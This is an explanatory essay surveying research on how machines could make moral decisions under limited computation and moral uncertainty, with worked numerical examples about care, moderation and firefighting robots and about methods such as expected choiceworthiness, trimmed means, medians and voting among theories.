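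A made-up example shows how a budget forces the choice between these errors. Let the budget be 55, and let α, β and p all be 1. The full map has five nodes and six links, so b is 11 and the planner can look only four steps ahead, which leads it to wrongly sanction the connector. If it merges the two extremists into one node and the two moderates into another, three nodes and two links remain. Then b is 5, and the planner can look ten steps ahead and get the right answer. Merging the connector with the extremists as well reduces b to 3 and lets the planner look 17 steps ahead, but the right answer is no longer among its options.

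In a real system, the planner has to pick its map before it does the calculation that would reveal which distinctions matter. In the model, a rule picks the map and the depth without using any of the planner's computation. The model also gives coarse maps an advantage, because a planner that has merged three accounts still gets exact predictions of how each of them will behave. A real system that lumped people together would probably predict their behaviour badly too. The example was constructed to produce the reversal and was not measured on any platform. If resentment faded quickly, sanctioning the connector could well be right, and real moderators do not know how fast it fades.

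### Are moral theories ways of saving effort?

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that the familiar moral theories are strategies for reasoning under different limits on computation. On this account, a utilitarian uses the available computation for breadth, adding up everyone's welfare in a simple way. A deontologist reduces the work by ruling out forbidden acts before the search begins. A contractualist, who asks whether an act can be justified to each person affected, considers few people but follows their objections a long way. A virtue ethicist does the computing in advance, by training dispositions that then need no lookahead. The researchers call these sketches caricatures and say they are not trying to settle which theory is true.

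Limits on time can explain some differences in moral reasoning. A nurse in an emergency relies on habit, while a health ministry with a year to plan adds up costs and benefits, and neither need have changed their values to do so. But the model's formulas do not support the stronger claim that the theories differ mainly in how their followers spend effort. In the model, the utilitarian adds up welfare, while the contractualist looks only at whoever does worst. Suppose one policy gives three patients welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6 each. The utilitarian picks the first policy because its total is 21 rather than 18, and the contractualist picks the second because its worst-off patient gets 6 rather than 1. Both have already considered every patient and finished every calculation, so more time or computation would not make them agree.

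Kanwal and colleagues point out that, under the formula for deontology, considering more people or looking further ahead reveals more occasions on which an act might break a rule, so the set of permitted acts shrinks and may end up empty. The three rules that left the tablet robot with no permitted action could therefore work well enough on a slow machine but rule out every action on a fast one.

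Kanwal and colleagues also argue that people who share the same values can disagree persistently because they direct their reasoning effort differently. This is plausible and partly testable. For example, one nurse might want to accept the woman's refusal because she is thinking about tonight, while another wants to override it because he is thinking about the next six months. If they care about the same things, they should converge once each has worked through the other's reasoning. If they still disagree, the difference in effort does not explain it. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people may also disagree about welfare itself, but their model measures everyone's regret against a single true welfare function, so it can represent a person with different ends only as someone who has miscalculated. A company that took the model as a full account of moral disagreement would therefore treat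 more computing power as the remedy for every objection.

### Acting on incomplete facts

The planner in the moderation example had an exact model of its world. Most machines have to act on probabilities, and this changes what counts as a good choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. She knows that one of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If death scores −100, a cure +100 and relief +90, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90.

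She should obviously prescribe A, although it is the only drug she knows is not the best. A machine that chose whichever act was most likely to be best would give this patient an even chance of dying. An auditor who later compared each prescription with the best drug available would mark A as an error every time. A fair auditor would compare it with the best choice given the information the doctor had. Machines can be judged this way only if they keep a record of the information they had.

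### Absolute rules and small risks

Expected value suits a consequentialist, but some deontologists hold that certain acts are wrong whatever good they would do, and a machine can seldom be sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the possible policies. A machine that refuses every act with any chance of breaking the rule can do almost nothing. In Huemer's example, any act might violate a rule against breaking promises, because the agent may have made a promise and forgotten it. If the machine refuses only when it is certain, the rule will hardly ever apply. The remaining policy is to refuse acts whose probability of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold between these extremes.

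Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for probability thresholds. Suppose a machine may act only if it is at least 95% sure that it will not break the rule, and it is considering two acts that are each 96% safe. It may do either act alone. But if the risks are independent, the chance that both acts are safe is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, which is below the threshold, so it may not do both.

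In one case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and someone with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The rule forbids killing anyone who does not know the danger they are causing, and each skier may or may not know. The risk of wrongly killing is acceptably small for each skier taken separately, but the risk that at least one of them is innocent is too high.

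A deontologist can reply that each shot should be judged alone, so both are permitted. But suppose the shooter could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would be too risky, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. Other defenders, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, apply the threshold to each potential victim instead of each act, which gives the same answer for one bullet as for two. Huemer and others answered that the puzzle returns when several acts each put the same person at risk. Huemer added that under this version it is better to expose a great many people to risks just under the threshold, even if someone is almost sure to be harmed, than to expose one person to a risk just over it.

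This is a practical problem for a machine because a programmer has to define what counts as one act. If the robot checks each act separately, a plan that is too risky as a single step may pass once it is split in two, and a planner that searches for permitted plans will tend to find such splits. Separate checks also miss risk that builds up over repeated acts. After 17 independent acts that are each 96% safe, the chance that none of them broke the rule is just under half. A designer could instead give the machine a total risk allowance of 5%, but one act with a 4% risk would use up most of it. The machine would then have to turn away the next patient, whose case might be identical to the last one. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal courts, which will almost certainly punish some innocent people if they convict without being certain of guilt.

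Another approach gives the rule a very large weight and caps the total value of everything weighed against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person scores −1,000, and saving lives can never add up to more than 100, however many are saved. The machine will never knowingly kill an innocent person, but it can accept up to a 10% risk of doing so when enough lives are at stake. This removes the sudden cut-off at a threshold, but the value of saving lives has to level off, so in a large disaster the machine gives almost no weight to the last thousand people it could save.

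Designers may have a machine ignore very unlikely outcomes to simplify its decisions. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that such an agent will act differently depending on how someone describes the world to it. For example, a robot that ignores any risk below 1% will take precautions against "a fall" with a probability of 1.5%, but not if the same risk is described as a fall in the bathroom, a fall in the corridor and a fall in the bedroom at 0.5% each.

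### Consequences nobody can foresee

A machine may not have usable probabilities for effects that are far enough in the future. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned this kind of ignorance into an objection to consequentialism. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, it depends on effects centuries from now. These effects may not fade with time, because small changes in what people do today alter who is born later, and those people's lives have effects of their own. Since we can't foresee most of what our acts will cause, consequentialism seems to imply that we know almost nothing about which acts are right.

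The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right might lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but it might equally lead to fewer, so it is sensible to ignore typhoons when choosing a hand. Lenman doubted that any principle strong enough to justify this was sound. Hilary Greaves (2016) defended it for cases like the pen, where the evidence is the same on both sides. She thought a problem remained when people have real but conflicting evidence and no idea how to weigh it, which she called complex cluelessness.

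A robot's reminder to take a tablet one evening is like the pen example, but a decision to put such robots in every home is not. It could free families from exhausting work or give them a reason to stop visiting, and it could make care cheaper or drive people out of nursing. There is some evidence for each of these effects, and small errors in their probabilities can matter a great deal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robots will certainly save one life this year and may also affect whether a million people survive some crisis decades from now. If they change the probability of the bad outcome by one in ten thousand, the expected number of deaths changes by 100. Nobody can estimate the probability that finely, or even say whether the robots would raise or lower it.

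A cautious designer might give the machine a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The machine would still need a rule for choosing when different figures in the range favour different acts. Andreas Mogensen has worried that a rule permitting any act favoured by at least one figure would permit practically anything. Greaves leaned towards the view that there is no determinate answer about what one ought to do in such cases, which may be true but gives the machine no way to choose.

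Consequentialists can also treat their theory as a criterion of right action rather than a decision procedure, and let the machine follow simple rules without estimating the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that we are just as clueless about which simple rules will turn out well over centuries. Feedback can show us which rules work over months, but we can't wait centuries for it. The effects of everyone following a rule for a long time may be somewhat easier to predict than the effects of a single act, though it is hard to say how much easier.

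Kanwal and colleagues avoid the whole problem by discounting the future. In the moderation example, each moment counts 90% as much as the one before, so a moment 50 steps ahead counts about half a percent as much as the present. This keeps the sums finite, but it is a substantial moral assumption. A utilitarian who thinks that people matter equally whenever they live would reject it as an account of what is valuable. The same utilitarian might accept it in a tablet robot, whose guesses about the next century would be worthless anyway. A design that did produce such guesses would be worse, because noise in its largest and least reliable numbers could determine its decisions.

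### Looking back from each possible ending

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that a decision-maker facing uncertainty imagine each way a choice could turn out and ask whether, looking back from there, the choice was defensible on what was known at the time. This method does not reduce everything to one expected value. In Hansson's example, the choice is between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii, and the coin toss is better. A person who loses the toss can still defend the decision, because the odds were good and the prize was far better than an apple, while a person who took the apple has to admit to passing up an even chance of the holiday.

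In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned this into a program. Its users list the available acts and, for each act, the branches that might follow and their probabilities. For every branch, the program constructs an argument that the act was acceptable even though things turned out that way. It then compares each act's branches with those of the other acts under each moral theory the users have chosen. An argument fails only if, by the theory's standard, its branch turned out worse than the rival branch and this was foreseeable because the act had worse prospects from the start. For each act, the program adds up the probabilities of the branches whose arguments did not fail, and it picks the act with the highest total.

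They tried it on an invented case. The night before a test, a student searches a university library's automated catalogue, and the system detects that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or make no recommendation. If it recommends the book, the student is 60% likely to use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out.

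If passing scores 1 and nothing else matters, the program recommends the book. The only argument that fails is the one for saying nothing in the case where the student fails the test. If the others finding out scores −1, recommending the book still has the higher expected value, at 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 against 0.30 for saying nothing. At −5, the value of recommending it drops to 0.29 and the program says nothing.

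That margin is small for such rough inputs. The program also accepts probabilities in words, and on its scale "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. Suppose a librarian says that the others will almost certainly not find out. Recommending the book is worth 0.44 if the probability is 2% and −0.06 if it is 12%, so the librarian's answer could support either decision.

Kolker and colleagues then added a rule against misusing personal data. Every branch of the recommendation breaks the rule, so all its arguments fail and its total is 0. Saying nothing has a total of 0.3, the probability that the student passes anyway, so the system chooses it. The method measures how much of an act's probability is open to criticism, but not how serious the criticism is. If the book told the student how to treat a poisoning, and "passing" meant surviving the night, the totals would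 be the same and the system would still protect the borrowing records by saying nothing.

They acknowledge that contradictory theories could combine into a "worst of both worlds" answer. They also let users place some goods in a higher class than others, so that no number of apples can equal a holiday in Hawaii. In that case, they concede, the program will give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday. Because the program judges each branch from its end, it can also overlook someone who suffered along the way but was compensated later.

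The most serious limitation is that people have to supply the branches. If nobody lists the branch in which the tablet makes the woman dizzy and she falls, the robot can't look back from it, and pressing her to take the tablet will seem easy to defend. Hansson sensibly advises searching for the likely developments that would be hardest to justify morally, but that search takes the same imagination and background knowledge that the machine was short of.

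*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single acts to sequences. In its example, Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so he has a 16% chance of surviving until the delivery. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission, which leaves each of them with a 25% chance of dying. If a death scores −10, stealing scores −5, while waiting scores −6 over one hour and −8.4 over two. If Carla needed her insulin more, so that stealing scored −7, a utilitarian planner that looked one hour ahead would have Hal wait, and one that looked two hours ahead would have him steal. A deontologist might object to the theft in either case, and the people responsible for the system have to rank the theories or declare them equal before it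 runs.

### Choosing a shortcut

Not every decision justifies the effort of listing and comparing branches. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a machine to decide how much thinking to do. The ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since this is almost never possible, the machine has a set of substitutes that take less effort. The most demanding is to bring the actual people together to negotiate. The machine can also simulate their negotiation using a model of what each person wants, or ask what would happen if everybody acted in the same way. The least demanding is to apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced.

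Levine and colleagues suggest scoring each method by multiplying each person's gains from the resulting arrangement, compared with no agreement, and then subtracting the resources the method uses. The machine uses the method with the highest expected score. The product of gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it favours arrangements in which nobody gains much less than the others.

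Suppose that on an ordinary evening the rule "message the nurse after a second refusal" gives the woman a gain of 2 and the nurse a gain of 3, and takes 1 unit of effort to apply. The product of the gains minus the effort is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Simulating a conversation between them would find a slightly better arrangement, with gains of 2 and 3.5, but would take 4 units of effort. The result would be 2 × 3.5 − 4 = 3, so the robot follows the rule. On an evening when the woman is frightened and the rule suits her badly, the simulation might be well worth the effort.

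This fills a gap in Bounded Morality, which treated choosing how to think as effortless, but the formula must be used with care. In Nash's theory, the units used for each person's gains don't matter, because changing them multiplies every product by the same amount. This is no longer true once the formula subtracts an amount for effort. If the robot records both people's gains in units half the size, the rule scores 4 × 6 − 1 = 23 and the simulation scores 4 × 7 − 4 = 24, so the robot switches from the rule to the simulation although nothing about the woman or the nurse has changed. The product can also be misleading when people lose, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to the same 6 as gains of 2 and 3. Nash's theory excludes arrangements that leave anyone worse off, but a machine that is guessing at people's preferences may propose one without detecting the error.

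Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible way to make their idea precise, so these faults are probably repairable. A harder problem is that the machine must estimate how good each method's answer will be before using that method. It can learn to do this for decisions it meets often. But a novel case may look routine because it resembles cases that the rule handled well, and the machine will then give little thought to a case that needs careful reasoning.

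The proposal is also based on one of the competing theories, contractualism. Levine and colleagues hope that people with other ideals will adapt it, and note that a utilitarian could also use shortcuts to approximate the greatest total welfare. But the utilitarian's shortcuts and the contractualist's would approximate different ideals, so a machine could choose its shortcuts perfectly by one standard and badly by the other.

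## Weighing moral theories by credence

A designer who can't tell which moral theory is correct can give a machine several theories, each with a credence, and have it combine their scores. The best-known way to do this is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The philosopher William MacAskill set out the rule in his doctoral thesis in 2014, and in 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed it for machines, arguing that designers should make them fundamentally uncertain about morality. The expected choiceworthiness of an act A is

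EC(A) = Σ C(T) × CW_T(A),

where the sum runs over the theories, C(T) is the credence in theory T, and CW_T(A) is the choiceworthiness that T assigns to A. The machine picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose the tablet robot has a credence of 0.7 in consequentialism and 0.3 in deontology. Under consequentialism, accepting the woman's refusal scores −2 and messaging the nurse scores −1.5, as before. Suppose that under deontology, accepting scores 0 and messaging scores −5. Weighted by credence, accepting totals 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 = −1.4, and messaging totals 0.7 × (−1.5) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.55. The robot therefore accepts the refusal, even though messaging scores higher under consequentialism, the theory it has more credence in.

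### Why take an average?

Following whichever theory has the highest credence would be simpler, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that the result then depends on how finely someone divides up the theories. In their example, a person has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more they matter, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism at 1% each. Utilitarianism then has the highest credence of any single theory, so she has to follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that she should act differently.

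A machine could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right. This method does not depend on how anyone counts theories, but unlike averaging, it ignores how wrong an act might be. An act with a 51% chance of being fine and a 49% chance of being gravely wrong seems reckless if the alternative is at worst slightly wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts. They imagine someone who is sure that she should not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken, which seems bizarre. They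 also argue that we can assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths are not a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The tablet robot's choice depended on the −5, which was made up. If deontology scores messaging at −1 instead, messaging totals −1.35 and the robot sends the message. Deontology doesn't supply either number. Even a theory that ranks every act and every gamble between acts provides only a scale like a thermometer's, where the ratio between two differences is meaningful but the size of a degree is a convention. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the theory, but it can reverse the robot's choice. Some theories provide only a ranking, with no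 distances between the acts they rank.

Sceptics conclude that no one can compare the sizes of moral differences across theories. MacAskill and colleagues answer that some comparisons are obvious. In their example, two utilitarians agree about everything except whether animals count, and it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value in both theories. On this assumption, a world with 100 humans scores 100 on either theory, and adding 800 animals leaves the score at 100 on one theory but raises it to 500 on the other. A designer who distrusted such judgements might rescale each theory's scores to cover the same range. That would cut the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the theory that counts animals, although the theories never disagreed about humans.

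For theories that are harder to compare, such as consequentialism and deontology, MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the scale as uncertain. They argue that a theory can have amplified versions, which rank acts identically but assign larger differences in value between them. For example, someone who values her family above strangers may come to value everyone equally, either because she decides her family matters less than she thought or because she decides strangers matter more. A machine could spread its credence over several such versions.

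This gives the machine a way to calculate, but it makes the largest numbers very influential. Suppose the tablet robot splits its 0.3 credence in deontology, giving 0.29 to a version in which messaging scores −1 and 0.01 to one in which it scores −1,000. The first version contributes −0.29 to the total and the second −10. The robot now accepts the refusal because of a version of the theory that its designers considered very unlikely.

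### The firefighter robot

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a case in which two moral theories disagree. A small firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes ahead of the human firefighters and has time for only one room. In the room on the right, a person has collapsed and will die unless the robot controls the flames. The room on the left has a closed door and four registered residents, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside. The utilitarian calculation favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. The example's version of deontology favours the right room because it treats saving someone in immediate danger as close to an absolute duty.

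| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The left room totals 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99. The right room totals 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98, so the robot goes right.

Deontology would decide the matter at a far lower credence. If its credence is p, the right room has the higher total whenever

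−2(1 − p) − 1,000p > −(1 − p) − 10,000p,

which simplifies to 9,001p > 1. Any credence above 1/9001, or about 0.011%, is enough. If one person in 9,000 held this deontological view and all the others were utilitarians, a robot that used those proportions as credences would still go right.

An absolute prohibition makes the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any nonzero credence in that second theory makes the expected choiceworthiness of lying minus infinity. But he should presumably also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then the rule cannot rank his options.

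MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite values cause the same trouble for decisions under factual uncertainty, so a solution for those decisions will probably work for moral uncertainty too. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but they concede that no wholly satisfactory solution exists, and a robot's designer needs one now. They also suggest treating an absolutist theory as if it only ranked the options. That avoids the infinity but discards the absolutist's claim that lying is much worse than the alternative. Leaving such theories out amounts to giving them a credence of zero, which they consider overconfident because no evidence could raise it. This objection has less force against a machine, since its designers can add a theory later.

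### A definition and four results

Fanaticism occurs when a theory with low credence controls the decision because it assigns very large numbers. Szabo and colleagues define this as a property of the rule for combining theories. They consider adding new theories to an original set, where the new theories have a combined credence of at most k, and k is less than one half. The new theories are dominant if the rule now ranks the acts exactly as it would using the new theories alone, and that ranking differs from the one it would give using the original theories alone. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any original theories and any set of acts, someone could add new theories that are dominant. It is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

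The requirement that this be possible in every case matters because it isn't always objectionable for a theory with low credence to dominate. For example, if two theories with equal credence disagree by equal amounts, a third theory with low credence can reasonably break the tie.

Szabo and colleagues prove results for four rules. Maximin picks the act whose worst score under any theory is highest. The k-trimmed highest mean discards the theories with the most extreme scores for an act, up to a combined credence of k at each end, before adding up the rest. The highest median picks the act with the highest median score, weighted by credence so that at most half the credence lies on either side of the median.

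| Rule | Left room | Right room | Robot's choice | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right | Pascalian |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right | Pascalian |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | −0.99 | −1.98 | Left | Fanatical only above 0.1 |
| Highest median | −1 | −2 | Left | Not fanatical for any k |

The proof for expected choiceworthiness divides all of a new theory's scores by its credence c, which cancels the effect of the low credence, and then multiplies them by a number large enough for the theory to outweigh the original ones. Maximin instead fails because it ignores credences and responds to any sufficiently pessimistic theory. If deontology scored the rooms at +1,000 and +2,000 instead, maximin would disregard it and the robot would go left.

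Deontology's credence of 0.01 is below the trimmed mean's limit of 0.1, so the trimmed mean discards that theory for both rooms. That leaves 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99 for the left room and 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98 for the right. (Szabo and colleagues print −1 and −2, the values after rescaling the remaining credence to 1, which lead to the same choice.) The median for each room is utilitarianism's score, because utilitarianism has more than half the credence.

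The result for the median is weaker than it may sound. A rule is fanatical only if it allows low-credence theories to dominate in every case, so one case where they can't is enough to show that a rule isn't fanatical. The proof uses a case in which a single theory starts with all the credence. When the other theories are evenly split, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can still determine the median.

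### The price of moderation

The highest median avoids fanaticism by ignoring most of what the theories imply about stakes. A theory with more than half the credence determines the choice in every case. With a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism, the robot goes left, and it would still go left if that room scored minus ten million under deontology. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

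But trimming creates a sharp boundary. When k is 0.1, deontology has no influence on the robot at a credence of 0.10. At 0.11, the totals are −1,100.89 for the left room and −111.78 for the right, so deontology determines the choice.

Because the rule discards whole theories, it can also pick an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. They score one act at 0, 9 and 10, and another at 0.1, 100 and 10.1, so all three rank the second act higher. With k at 0.1, the rule trims nothing from the first act, which totals 6.9. It discards the score of 100 from the second act, which then totals 6.09, or 6.77 after rescaling, so the machine picks the first act. A designer can fix this by trimming exactly 0.1 of the credence from each end of every act's scores, removing only part of a theory's weight where necessary.

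Another remedy is to equalise the theories' scales before averaging. Bogosian's procedure for machines divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If a theory only ranks the options, the procedure assigns points by rank. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes a system that follows this procedure, using language models trained on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Bogosian wanted to measure the spread over a broad, representative set of acts, so that a theory could still treat some choices as more important than others. Takeshita and colleagues used only the acts under consideration because they found such a set hard to choose.

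With only two acts, that choice makes every theory's preference equally strong, so the theories favouring one room win if they have more than half the credence. Adding a third act can change this, even if every theory ranks it last. Suppose the firefighter robot can also wait in the hallway. Both theories rank this last, at −3 for utilitarianism and −11,000 for deontology. Including it changes the spread of each theory's scores, so deontology now needs a credence of only about 0.38 for the robot to go right.

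In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects more generally to methods that avoid comparing theories, including this kind of rescaling. Over a series of decisions, these methods can lead to choices that are worse in expected moral value according to every theory involved. Suppose a machine gives three theories a credence of one third each and receives three proposals in turn. Each proposal scores +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, with a different theory losing each time, and rejecting a proposal scores 0. After rescaling, two theories outweigh one, so the machine accepts all three proposals, and the total on every theory is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Choosing the option with the highest median score also leads the machine to accept all three, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads it to reject each one. Sensitivity to stakes is therefore worth keeping, even though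 it also allows fanaticism.

Designers who give up on a common scale can instead rank the theories, as in the planner that Kolker and colleagues built, so that a lower theory matters only when options are tied under all those above it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) replaces the single reward that a learning machine usually maximises with a separate score for each theory, and a designer can then combine these scores by voting.

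### Small errors in large numbers

Limited reasoning makes fanaticism more damaging, although this is an inference from the firefighter example and not one of Szabo and colleagues' results. Suppose the robot gets deontology's score for a room wrong by 1,000, perhaps because smoke makes it hard to tell whether the shape on the floor is a person. The mistake changes that room's total by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while the utilitarian difference between the rooms contributes only 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. An error in applying the theory with 1% credence therefore has about ten times the effect of the theory with 99% credence.

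This error would not change the choice in the original example, where deontology's scores are 9,000 apart, but it could when the scores are close. If each room contained someone in immediate danger and the correct deontological score for both was −10,000, a 1% error in one score would shift that room's total by 1. That is enough to outweigh the utilitarian difference, so the robot might leave more people to die. More rooms make this worse, because the robot picks the highest total and so tends to pick a room whose score it has overestimated. By its own rule, a robot with a few seconds to spare should spend them refining the deontological scores, even though hardly any of its stakeholders accept deontology.

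Trimming and the median remove this source of error, but the robot still depends on its utilitarian estimate. Going left is better only if there is more than a 25% chance that the four residents are at home. The robot guessed 50% from a hallway, and under these rules the other theories can't offset an error in that guess.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should depend on how reliably a machine can apply each theory in its situation. They move the robot to a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin for dozens of patients, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. With little time to think, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and calculates that it should save the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. Szabo and Modgil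 therefore give utilitarianism a reliability factor of 0.1 for the left room, which reduces its credence there, and leave its credence for the right room unchanged. Rules can also lose credence in situations their makers did not foresee. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park should not keep out an ambulance.

Since the credences now differ between acts, the machine can prefer an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose, with made-up scores, that utilitarianism gives the left room 10 and the right room 8, while deontology gives them 2 and 1. With equal credences, the left room wins by 6 to 4.5. If the reliability factor cuts utilitarianism's credence for the left room from 0.5 to 0.05, and the machine rescales the credences to sum to 1, the left room's total drops to about 2.7, below the right room's 4.5. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such reversals.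 They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better than its rival in each group of patients but worse overall because the groups differ in size. They think the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and not necessarily a fault in the machine's choice.

That defence is hard to accept in the made-up case. The right room was chosen only because weight moved from a theory with large scores to one with small scores. A slow processor is not evidence against utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness. It would be more natural to correct the unreliable estimate itself by reducing the insulin's expected value to reflect the chance that the blockade ends. In the original hallway, cutting utilitarianism's credence would give even more weight to deontology, which already determined the choice. Szabo and Modgil are right, though, that credences taken from simple,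 fully described dilemmas are a poor guide to how much a machine should trust its own calculations.

### Who sets the numbers?

Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, at 32%, 31% and 37%. A designer could survey the public instead. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, in a project described by TU Delft, applied moral uncertainty to transport policy using a latent class choice model, a statistical method that groups people by their choices and estimates the size of each group. Whether to survey philosophers or the public is contested, since philosophers have thought more about the theories but patients and residents have to live with the results.

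Using survey shares as credences also weakens the argument for averaging. Deontology does not have a 1% chance of being correct just because 1% of people accept it, so the analogy with betting on an unknown digit of pi no longer applies. Szabo and colleagues treat credences as a measure of support in society, so they must defend averaging as a fair compromise between people, which is a different claim.

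The credences also hardly matter in cases like the firefighter's. Even if a survey of 1,000 people found nobody who accepted deontology, it could not show that support was below 1 in 9,001. The person who chose the value −10,000 had far more influence on the robot than everyone who answered the survey.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) traces both the lack of a common scale and the dominance of high-stakes theories to the way people assign these scores. Makins proposes asking how much the decision-maker would desire an option, supposing the theory were true, instead of how much value the theory gives it. All the answers then come from one person, who can compare the strength of their own desires. This is a promising way to avoid scores that don't reflect anyone's concerns, although a person can still report an extreme desire. It helps less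 with a firefighting robot, which has no desires of its own and would have to use those of the people it serves. Its designers would then have to decide how to compare the strength of different residents' desires.

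## Letting moral theories vote

Voting lets a machine combine moral theories without the common scale that averaging needs. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman base voting on a principle they call proportional say, under which each theory influences the decision in proportion to its credence, regardless of the size of its scores. This also prevents fanaticism, where a theory with low credence controls the decision because its scores are huge. When theories share a scale, as two versions of utilitarianism might, Ecoffet and Lehman recommend averaging them first and giving the result a single vote.

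### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property people would want. Applied to moral theories, his theorem shows that no rule that works without chance can meet three conditions when there are three or more acts and the theories may rank them in any order. First, if every theory prefers one act to another, the machine should not choose the lower-ranked act (the Pareto condition). Second, adding a new act should not make the machine switch from one of the old acts to another (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Third, no single theory, fixed in advance, should settle every decision.

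The tablet robot can show why. Suppose it has a credence of one third in each of three theories, which rank its options from best to worst as follows:

- accept the refusal, remind her again, message the nurse;
- remind her again, message the nurse, accept the refusal;
- message the nurse, accept the refusal, remind her again.

Two of the three theories prefer accepting to reminding, two prefer reminding to messaging, and two prefer messaging to accepting. Whatever the robot does, theories holding two thirds of its credence prefer another option. Suppose it breaks the tie by accepting the refusal. If its speaker then fails, so that it can't remind her, messaging the nurse wins a majority vote between the remaining options, even though nothing about accepting or messaging has changed.

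The theorem shows that no rule can satisfy every condition, but designers can choose which one to give up. Most would keep the Pareto condition, although the context-dependent credences that Szabo and Modgil proposed can violate it.

A machine can also get around the theorem by drawing one theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and doing whatever that theory ranks highest. This method can never choose a compromise. If one theory scores three acts at 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0, the machine will never pick the middle act, which almost completely satisfies both. Ecoffet and Lehman also imagine a theory, with a credence of 0.1%, that opposes all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever. A machine that draws a theory for every decision will more likely than not have drawn that one after about 700 decisions.

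### Spending a budget of votes

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting methods that don't rely on chance. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program, and every program gets the same budget of votes for a run of decisions. At each step, a program can cast any number of votes for or against each action. The machine multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence, takes the action with the highest total and reduces each program's budget according to the votes it cast. A program that has used up its budget has no influence until the run ends. The programs all learn at once, by trial and error, to get the best results by their own theories' standards. Ideally, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no program can do better by changing only its own votes.

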